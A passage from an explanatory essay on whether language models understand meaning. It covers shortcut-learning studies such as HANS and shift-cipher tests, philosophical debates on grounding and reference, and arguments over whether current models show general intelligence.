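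Suppose every item also has a mirrored twin, with the same reason and two statements but the opposite claim, so that the other statement is the right choice. The rule still chooses the statement with "not", so it gets the twins of the 39 items wrong and the twins of the other 25 right. That makes 64 right out of 128. If half of its 72 guesses are also right, it gets 100 out of 200, or 50%. A stronger clue would not help, because a rule that was right in 60 of the 64 items would be wrong in the twins of those 60. Combining hundreds of clues would not help either, because a system that reads only the two statements must make the same choice in an item and its twin, and is right in exactly one of them. A system that followed the argument would change its choice when the claim changed, and could get all 200 right.

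When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, its best score was still 71%. On a mirrored test with the full items, its best score was 53% and its average 50%. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

Niven and Kao also tried to explain BERT's original score of 77% by adding up the gains from each extra sentence. BERT's best score with the statements alone was 71%. Adding the reason raised it by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which together account for the difference. This argument is weak because it compares only the luckiest runs. In a typical run, BERT did worse with either extra sentence than with the statements alone. The mirrored test is much better evidence, but it shows only what BERT learned from 1,210 training examples full of clues. BERT might have learned something else from a different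 training set. Niven and Kao call BERT a very strong learner because it relied on "not" less than simpler systems did and had learned when to ignore the word.

### Three rules about word overlap

Shortcuts can also involve sentence structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on inference data had learned to predict that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever the two overlap in certain ways. They described three such rules, each of which often gives the right answer.

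| The premise implies any hypothesis that... | Example where the rule is right | Example where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
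| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

Models could learn these rules from the training data, where they usually give the right answer. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples agree with the lexical overlap rule and only 261 conflict with it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rules give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers trained BERT and three other systems on MultiNLI and then tested them on HANS.

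BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, the four systems mostly scored below 10%. When the hypothesis swapped the two people, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT scored 0%. Guessing would have given 50%, so a system that is almost always wrong must be following a rule that gives the wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to the training data, an increase of about 8%, without repeating any of the test items. BERT now did very well on HANS. To check whether it had only memorised the sentence types, they repeated the experiment with some types left out of the added examples. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. All the passive sentences added to the training data were ones that don't imply it,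 so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to treat a passive sentence as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

Researchers have since made similar arguments about mathematics and logic. They changed details that should not matter in math test problems, and used artificial puzzles called SimpleLogic to test logic.

### Predicting failures from the training task

People can test GPT-4 or a later chatbot without first training it on examples from the same dataset, so it has less opportunity to learn that dataset's accidental clues. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that we can still predict where such models will fail. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the words before it. They ask what problem a system developed to solve, as biologists do when they explain why birds that hide thousands of seeds have better spatial memories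 than related birds that hide few. Language models developed to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

If only one output fits the input, the first factor should determine the answer. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so several outputs usually remain possible, and the second factor then affects the choice. Suppose a model is decoding a secret message and has two candidates, an odd sentence, which is correct, and a familiar one. It estimates that the coded text is nine times as probable if the message is the odd sentence as if it is the familiar one. If the familiar sentence is 20 times as common in general,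 the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do so.

They tested this with shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The most common shifts on the internet are 1, 3 and 13. People often use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could surely decode a shift of 2. For one message with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the message actually said that something had not been exactly planned from the beginning.

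The content of the message also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with odd words in a scrambled order. Its preference for likely sentences is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. It helps with most messages, because they make sense, and fails on those that don't. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting, which is sensible, but it is a mistake with a shift cipher because the letters already determine the answer.

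A comparison of sorting tasks supports the claim that frequency is the cause. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in each, scoring 82% and 80%. McCoy and colleagues stress that they do not claim models cannot do the rare tasks. In most of the experiments they did not prompt the model to work step by step, and they accept that this lowers the scores.

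A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported results from some of the same tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better on the rare tasks. GPT-4 had scored 3% at forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, and o1 scored 99.9%. But o1 still decoded 92% of the most likely messages and only 47% of the least likely. It also wrote a longer chain of thought for unlikely answers, and when the lists were harder to sort, it was worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. So training for reasoning weakened the effects without removing them. Later reasoning models may well do better.

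### Marcus's case for symbolic machinery

McCoy and colleagues suggest that one remedy might be to add parts that do not depend on probability, such as a module that runs Python code. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for this kind of combination, which he calls neurosymbolic AI, for 25 years. Neural networks recognise patterns, and classical programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols, help with planning and reasoning. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argued against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and wrote that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

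Marcus's main example is Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a language model writes and edits software. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes the central part of the program as largely one big set of if–then rules with 486 branch points, inside a loop that involves no chance. Marcus argues that Anthropic built it this way because language models are too probabilistic and erratic, and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He adds that whenever a model runs code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work.

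Marcus is right that a fixed program can make a system more reliable, but his example does not show how much of the improvement comes from the rules, because the language model still has to write the software. To separate the two contributions, we would need to run the same rules with an older model, and the new model without the rules.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also cites a Tufts University study on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings between pegs. Models that control robots solved small versions but failed as the researchers added rings. Marcus concludes that such models have not learned a general solution, unlike people who master the puzzle. The study also tested a hybrid system with a symbolic planner, which he takes as support for his view. A good result from the hybrid would show that a planner helps, but not that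 a network cannot learn to plan. OpenAI's o1 suggests some caution here, because it largely closed the gap between common and rare tasks, and OpenAI describes it as a model trained to reason through a chain of thought, without mentioning a separate symbolic part.

### Replies to the shortcut view

Many of the best-known results come from small models with narrow training. A network trained on 1,210 arguments will use whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Current chatbots have seen far more varied text, and the HANS experiments suggest that variety helps, since a modest number of counterexamples corrected most of BERT's mistakes. At the 2020 workshop on GPT-3 that Tamkin and colleagues summarise, some participants thought that language models were destined to exploit spurious correlations. Another replied that a large enough body of text contains "natural experiments".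 For example, newspapers might report how many people took the bus in a town that raised its fares and in a similar town nearby that did not. A model could learn about causes from such cases, much as economists do.

This reply works well against the claim that shortcuts are inevitable, but less well against the claim that they are common. GPT-4 had trained on an enormous amount of text and still failed at a shift of 2, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested on two-step questions in 2024 were also large. More text adds counterexamples to many shortcuts, but uncommon cases still make up only a small share of it.

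People and animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who memorises a chapter and does better in a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the history. They also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", even some careful readers say that Jerry played the violin, which is the mistake the subsequence rule would produce. So a system that sometimes relies on a shortcut may still understand what it reads.

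However, people who took the HANS test had a different pattern of errors from the models. Online workers got 76% right and were about equally accurate whether the rules worked or failed. Three linguists got 97%. The models were nearly perfect when the rules worked and nearly always wrong when they failed. People may sometimes use these rules, but the models seem to have relied on them almost entirely for this task.

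The models may still have learned other things. Other researchers had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing the subject of a sentence from the object. Yet it scored 0% when HANS swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had the information it needed, but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it to use this information for inference. If so, BERT failed because of how it made its decisions, not because it was generally ignorant of grammar. For the same reason, Niven and Kao's "nothing" may be true of what BERT learned about arguments from their dataset, but it should not be extended to what BERT knew about language.

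Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argues that how a model reaches an answer matters even when the answer is right, because someone who blurts out the correct answer without thinking has not understood the question. In his view, understanding requires reliable behaviour, but that may not be enough, whereas an internal representation sufficiently like the one the speaker intended is enough. He cites HANS as a case where models use rules that conflict with what people mean, but he doesn't conclude that models cannot learn meaning. He thinks they understand parts of language, though not in the way people understand each other. If Moore is right, an altered test can show that a model lacks a reliable method, but researchers may also have to look inside the model to show that it has the right one.

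## The view that meaning comes from conceptual roles and shared language

Evidence of shortcuts does not settle whether a system can learn meaning from text, because a model that takes shortcuts might still know what its words mean. Bender and Koller argue that a system cannot learn meaning this way, and philosophers who disagree have challenged different steps of their argument. Some deny that every meaning depends on a link to something outside language. Others accept that words need such a link but argue that text already has one, because the people who wrote it were talking about the world.

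### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without showing that it is. Many words, such as "justice" and "wit", have meaning although nobody can point to what they stand for. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, but people understand the phrase well enough to argue about whether one is possible. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they referred to different objects, so their meaning must involve more than reference.

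Ordinary objects raise a similar problem. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but they would also recognise a glass one as a stamp, or a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a stamp is roughly something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, although nobody had redefined "stamp".

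The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.
2. These relations shape what people write, so text contains clues to them.
3. A model that learns to predict text can develop internal states with some of the same relations.
4. Therefore such a model can have at least part of the meaning of its words.

Piantadosi and Hill support the second premise by noting, in a comparison like Guerzhoy's, that astronomers can infer gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them. They treat the third premise as an empirical question. Researchers cannot determine how a model's internal states are related just by knowing what it was trained on, so they have to examine the states themselves, for example by comparing them with human concepts.

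The examples show that reference cannot be the whole of meaning, but they are weaker evidence that an entire vocabulary could be meaningful without reference. Van Duijn and colleagues mention "prime number" and "quark" as further concepts that people do not get directly from perception. But a child who learns what a prime number is has usually counted real objects first, and physicists proposed quarks to explain experimental results. People may be able to understand such words only because they can connect other words to things they have seen or done.

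A closed web of relations could also fit more than one world. Suppose "north", "east", "south" and "west" name four directions, but a model has no information about which word names which. There are 24 ways to match the words to the directions. Given that north is opposite south and east is opposite west, eight remain. Given also that going clockwise from north leads to east, then south, then west, four remain. These differ only by quarter-turns, so no further facts about how the directions relate to one another can rule any of them out.

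Text contains other facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. A reader who could already recognise the sun could use this fact to work out which way is east, but for any other reader "sun" is another word to match to something. Similarly, a reader who did not know which way was clockwise could reverse all the directions without contradicting the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that relations among words are not enough for meaning. There are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, they say, and unless some of our concepts were connected more directly to the world, only an extraordinary coincidence could give us a network that suits it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly concludes that even on theories where a word's meaning is its role in inference, speakers need to be able to point at an animal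 and say "this is a cat", and to act on what they hear.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they claim only that models have part of the meaning. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's conceptual role, and grant that the octopus lacks others, such as what a coconut looks like. In the compass example, the relations ruled out 20 of the 24 possibilities, so the model had learned something about the directions even though it could not point north. But Piantadosi and Hill also write that having the right relations lets someone work out what a word refers to. This is true of a person who can already recognise letters and payments, but the octopus can recognise neither.

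Logical words may be an exception. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations could be enough to give "and" its meaning, because it makes a true sentence only when both of its parts are true. A symbol that follows this pattern seems to mean "and". But if we swap "true" and "false" throughout, the same pattern describes "or", which makes a false sentence only when both parts are false. Something still has to distinguish truth from falsehood, perhaps the practice of asserting only what one believes.

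### Reference through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference, but argue that a model may be able to inherit it. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from an article that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his belief fits Gödel better. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand spelling the same sentence, they would not be saying anything about either man.

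Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They take this idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In Kripke's account, someone names a thing, others learn the name from that person, and the name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each group was talking about the liquid on its own planet. Putnam also noted that the many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they rely on experts who know the difference.

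Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A speaker's word can refer to something because the community's use of the word goes back to that thing, even if the speaker has never encountered it and has false beliefs about it.
2. A model learns its words from text that such a community wrote.
3. Learning words from this text can make the model part of the community in the relevant sense.
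4. Therefore a model's words can refer to things in the world.

The second premise is a reply to the claim that training data contain only form. The strings in the data have a history, and Luke's case suggests that this history can fix what a word refers to even if the learner knows nothing about that history. The third premise is much less certain. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots' fluent use of language is evidence for it, but they do not claim to have proved it.

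Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Bender and Koller may be too, because they ask a different question. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what its words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer at all. The name in a photocopy of Luke's message still refers to Peano, but the photocopier does not understand it. Unlike a photocopier, a language model composes new sentences, but we need more evidence than the fact that its words refer to show that it understands them.

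One objection to the third premise is that a speaker must intend to use a word as the community does, and that a model intends nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, or Luke would be referring to Gödel. Nor can it require explicit thoughts about language, because small children refer to things without such thoughts. They suggest that an implicit intention to follow the community's use might be enough, and leave open whether models have one. A possible answer from Piantadosi and Hill is that a model has an intention if its words come from an internal representation of what they mean. But this can persuade only someone who already accepts that the representation has meaning.

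Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say he had joined our language community and could refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to the claim that reference always requires the senses. It is less useful for judging models, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to leave the chamber, which may be why we readily believe he means what he writes.

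In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that reference can pass through text, but argues that the historical chain behind a name does not explain how a model uses the name. For example, a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The name's history connects it to both cities, so something inside the model must select the right one in context. Rhee suggests that training turns the many ways people describe and discuss each city into patterns of numbers that the model can use. He calls the result derivative reference and does not claim that it amounts to human understanding. His proposal is easier to test than the claim about history because researchers can look for these patterns and change them.

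### The vector grounding problem

Language models represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and calculate new vectors from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors can be about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret the output. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and argue that discussions of it often confuse five kinds of grounding.

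| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a word or internal state with the thing it is about | "dog" with actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word with sensory or motor representations | "dog" with a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | a word with other words | "dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the interpretations of people in a conversation | two speakers agree on what they mean by "dog" |
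| Epistemic | a word with stored information | "dog" with a database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation with another. A mental image of a dog, for instance, is itself a representation, so we still need to explain what makes it about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

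To show that sensory data are not enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network then trains on the recordings by predicting what comes next. It would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but would have no more direct contact with the world than a text-only model, since both learn from records of people's experience. They accept that the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does.

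Their solution comes from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a state represents depends at least partly on its function, which defenders of the theories usually understand as what the state was selected for. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but indicating fire is not its function, so smoke without fire is not an error. By contrast, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured cells that did so. If one of these cells fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

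The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. The internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both:

1. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so.
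2. People write about the world, so a model that trains on their text can develop states that carry information about it.
3. Further training that rewards accurate answers can select states because they carry this information.
4. Therefore some of a model's internal states can represent things in the world.

They defend the second premise with the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any and can talk about it only because of what others have said or written. The third premise depends mainly on training with human feedback. When human raters prefer true answers, training is more likely to preserve internal states that help the model produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow areas such as board games, where keeping track of the pieces helps a model predict the next move.

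On this account, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, probably lacks such grounding because nothing in its training gave its states the function of representing the world correctly. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they discuss newer models that control robots, including Google's Gemini Robotics. These models are better candidates for grounding than CLIP because training on actions and their results can select internal states for helping the robot bring about a particular outcome.

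*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges the third premise. It argues that after pretraining, a model's internal states represent only which words occur together, and that fine-tuning directs them towards what people believe, not towards the world. Suppose everyone who rates a model's answers thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training would then favour a state that produces the answer "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra. When the raters' beliefs are true, a state that tracks the beliefs and a state that tracks the world produce the same answers, so we cannot tell from good performance which one the model has.

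This is a serious objection to relying on human feedback. It is weaker against reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because a program that crashes earns no reward even if everyone expected it to work. But most of these checks are for mathematics and code, so they cannot show that a model's word "dog" is about dogs.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, explain why even looking inside a model may not settle the matter. They distinguish whether an internal mechanism contributes to success now from whether training kept it because of that contribution. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", they showed that the Texas pattern affected the answer, but not why training had produced or kept it. In their own tests on a simple simulated agent and on word vectors, Quigley and Maynard likewise found evidence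 that particular mechanisms contributed to performance, but could not certify that the mechanisms had been kept for that reason.

Their simulated agent also shows that the ability to interpret single symbols does not guarantee the ability to interpret combinations of them. It interpreted symbols such as WEST accurately but failed on a combination that the researchers had withheld from it, even though combining its own interpretations according to the intended rule would have given the right result. Quigley and Maynard also warn that if researchers supply the tool that turns a model's internal state into a meaning, the interpretation should be attributed to the tool until there is evidence that the model makes it too.

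Critics also object that carrying information is not the same as understanding. In a comment on the 2026 post, Wolfgang Stegemann points out that a thermometer tracks the temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that representation does not imply understanding, and compare a model's states to brain cells that detect edges without understanding what an edge is. Their argument, if it succeeds, shows that something inside a model can be about the world, but leaves open whether the model understands anything.

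### Degrees of grounding and borrowed meaning

In *"Understanding AI"* (2024), the philosopher Holger Lyre argues that grounding comes in degrees and has three dimensions. Functional grounding concerns the roles that a system's internal states play, social grounding concerns its place in a language community, and causal grounding concerns its connections to the things it talks about. Lyre finds basic evidence of all three in language models and concludes that they already understand language in an elementary sense. He considers signs that they develop world models a strong argument for this conclusion.

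With this approach, we can describe systems that are strong in one respect and weak in another. A text-only model may have learned thousands of relations between words but have only indirect connections to objects, while a robot that has learned ten words by handling blocks has direct connections but has learned very few relations. To say which is better grounded overall, we would have to decide how much each dimension matters, which we cannot do from measurements alone.

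In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025), Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue that models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected the content of the training text to the world, so a model can use that content to produce true sentences without making the connection itself. Its success therefore does not show that it has grounded its words. This challenges all the accounts above, because each treats something the model got from human writing as part of the model's own meaning.

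The objection is strongest if a solution has to start without any meaning. Quigley and Maynard describe such a standard, under which an explanation of how symbols get their meaning must not assume the meanings it is trying to explain. A text-only model clearly does not start without meaning in this sense, but neither does Luke when he learns the name "Peano", or anyone who learns about uranium from a book, and we do not usually say that their words lack reference.

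Floridi and colleagues could reply that people do not borrow all of their references. Harnad's child, who learns about zebras from a description, can already recognise horses and stripes, whereas a text-only model has learned "horse" and "stripe" from descriptions too. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model's complete dependence on people makes it substantially different from animals and humans. The disagreement is about whether a system can borrow all of its references, or needs some of its own before it can borrow the rest.

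### What evidence could decide

This dispute is partly about how to define "meaning". Experiments cannot settle whether meaning requires communicative intent or only conceptual role, whether entirely borrowed reference counts as reference, or whether a state needs a history of selection to represent something. Philosophers can still argue for particular answers, for example by showing that a definition would lead to the absurd conclusion that Luke cannot talk about Peano.

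Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models, thinks researchers should settle whether models are grounded by examining whether their representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Researchers can test whether a model's concepts relate to each other as people's do, and can intervene on an internal state to check what it represents. These tests would bear directly on the claims about conceptual role, but they could not show that conceptual role is all there is to meaning.

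Researchers could also test whether human feedback makes a model track the world or only people's beliefs. They could train two copies of a model on the same text, then reward one for true answers and the other for answers most people believe, using questions on which these answers often differ. If an internal state became more influential only in the first copy, and predicted the truth on new questions where most people were wrong, that would be evidence that training had selected it for tracking the facts. If the same state developed equally in both copies, rewarding truth would probably not explain it.

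## The view that language models already show general intelligence

Some researchers think we can recognise intelligence in a model without first settling how its words get their meaning. They argue that a system is intelligent if it solves new problems in many subjects about as well as people do, even if it works very differently from a brain. This claim about ability also bears on whether models understand meaning or rely on shortcuts. A system that relied entirely on shortcuts could hardly reason well about medicine, law and mathematics, and it would be at least surprising if a system that could do so attached no meaning to its words.

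### The "Sparks" paper

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research described their tests of an early version of GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience, a definition 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994. They used the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system with these abilities at the human level, as The Decoder reported at the time.

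Bubeck and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code to draw a unicorn. They then changed the code heavily, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. To do this, it had to work out which shapes in the altered code made up the head and where a horn should go. It succeeded, and Bubeck told Eisenstein in *A test of artificial intelligence* that this was "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". The changes made the test more informative, because a stored drawing of a unicorn would not have shown GPT-4 where to put the horn in the new version. But one success does not show how often the model would fail at similar tasks.

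Another test was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to support the laptop, and putting the bottle and the nail on top. WinBuzzer (2023) reported that the researchers wondered whether they were seeing a new form of intelligence.

Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, could not plan before it started writing, and could not solve a Sudoku puzzle. They also listed several other areas where it regularly failed.

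Many critics objected to the method. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote with Krakauer about the debate over understanding, told Eisenstein that nobody could repeat the experiments because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. Other researchers found that later versions behaved quite differently from those in published studies. Without the training data, they also could not check whether GPT-4 had already seen similar tests. Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM that the claim was too vague to assess, since someone could equally call a calculator an early and incomplete AGI.

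A more general objection predates the paper. As *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) explains, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that test scores measure skill, and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. On this view, a long list of impressive results may show only what the training covered. The unicorn test is some evidence against that, but it was too informal to settle the matter.

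### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that it does. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, start with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They refine this to sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. A pocket calculator, for example, has great depth in arithmetic but no breadth.

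They rely on clear cases rather than an exact threshold, because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, they also think people often ask too much of machines. No human is perfect or has mastered every subject, and an intelligent system need not work like a human brain or outperform one.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

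1. A system has general intelligence if it has enough breadth and depth, and people are clear examples of how much is enough.
2. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models perform about as broadly and as well as people whom we consider generally intelligent.
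5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In March 2025 researchers reported that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second level is expert performance, including gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is superhuman performance, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is irrelevant because very few people reach it.

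The second and third premises rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a stranger discusses physics sensibly, writes a good poem and helps to fix a bicycle, the best explanation is that she is intelligent. None of these proves it alone, but each adds to the evidence. The inference is weaker when other explanations are plausible, and a machine's success could have explanations that we rarely need to consider for a person. The machine may have memorised the answers, or its developers may have trained it for the specific test it is taking.

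### Parrots, world models and bodies

Chen and colleagues reply to a series of objections. The first is that models are stochastic parrots and so must fail on truly new problems. Olympiad results are some evidence against this, since the organisers set new problems each year, although these may still resemble old ones.

Critics often express the same worry by saying that models can interpolate (fill in the gaps between known examples) but not extrapolate (go beyond them). A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, replied that this distinction breaks down when examples differ in very many ways. Suppose we have 99 examples and measure one quantity. A new example from the same source has a 98% chance of falling between the smallest and largest values. If we measure 100 independent quantities, the chance of falling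 within the range on all of them is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Text varies in far more than 100 ways, so nearly every new sentence is an extrapolation in this sense. That makes "models only interpolate" a poor objection, but it does not show that models extrapolate well. A sum in an unfamiliar base and a new sentence about the weather may both lie outside the examples, yet a model may be much better at one than the other.

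Another objection is that language models lack world models. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. For example, someone who knows that a glass would break on a stone floor but probably not on a cushion has a model of falling glasses. They can then point out that current chatbots correctly answer many questions about such hypothetical cases.

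This answer relies on too weak a definition of a world model. Most people who ask whether a language model has a world model want to know whether it keeps track of a situation internally and uses that to produce its answers. A long enough list of questions about glasses, with the right answers beside them, would count as a world model under Chen and colleagues' definition. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Ali Hasan noted that the definition also conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room, and that Chen and colleagues do not address this.

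Critics also object that a language model has no body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it communicated with us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objected that Hawking had a body throughout his life. Conner thought the serious version of the objection is that general intelligence requires responding to feedback from one's surroundings, which need not involve a human body. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) similarly argue that infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention, and that these experiences support abstract reasoning later.

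The alien example shows that we would not need to see a body to recognise intelligence. Hawking's case shows only that an adult can keep his intelligence after losing most of his movement. Neither example shows whether a system could become intelligent without ever having acted in the world. But if a model turns out to have the relevant abilities, the fact that children acquire them differently is no objection to calling it intelligent.

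A related objection is that models know only words. Chen and colleagues reply that language is our most powerful tool for recording knowledge about reality. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gave a good example of what language may leave out. He said that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, and judges often have decisive reasons that they do not write down. Unlike the general claim about words, this would be easy to test by comparing a model's decisions with those of judges in new cases where the written law supports one outcome and experienced lawyers expect the court to choose the other.

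Chen and colleagues give shorter replies to three further objections, and philosophers on Daily Nous disputed each of them.

| Objection | Reply from Chen and colleagues | Response on Daily Nous |
|---|---|---|
| Models do not set their own goals. | An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and the oracle example assumes that it does not. |
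| Models state falsehoods with confidence. | People have false memories and biases too. | A professor can usually say which topics she is unsure of, and her mistakes are easier to predict. |
| Models need far more data than children do. | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one. | A gap this large suggests that children learn in a different way. |

The reply about chess seems right, because how long someone took to learn a skill does not affect how good they are at it now. But the 1994 definition of intelligence that Bubeck and colleagues used includes learning from experience. By that definition, slow learning is a weakness in intelligence, even if the resulting skill is excellent.

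### Whether people and models are comparable

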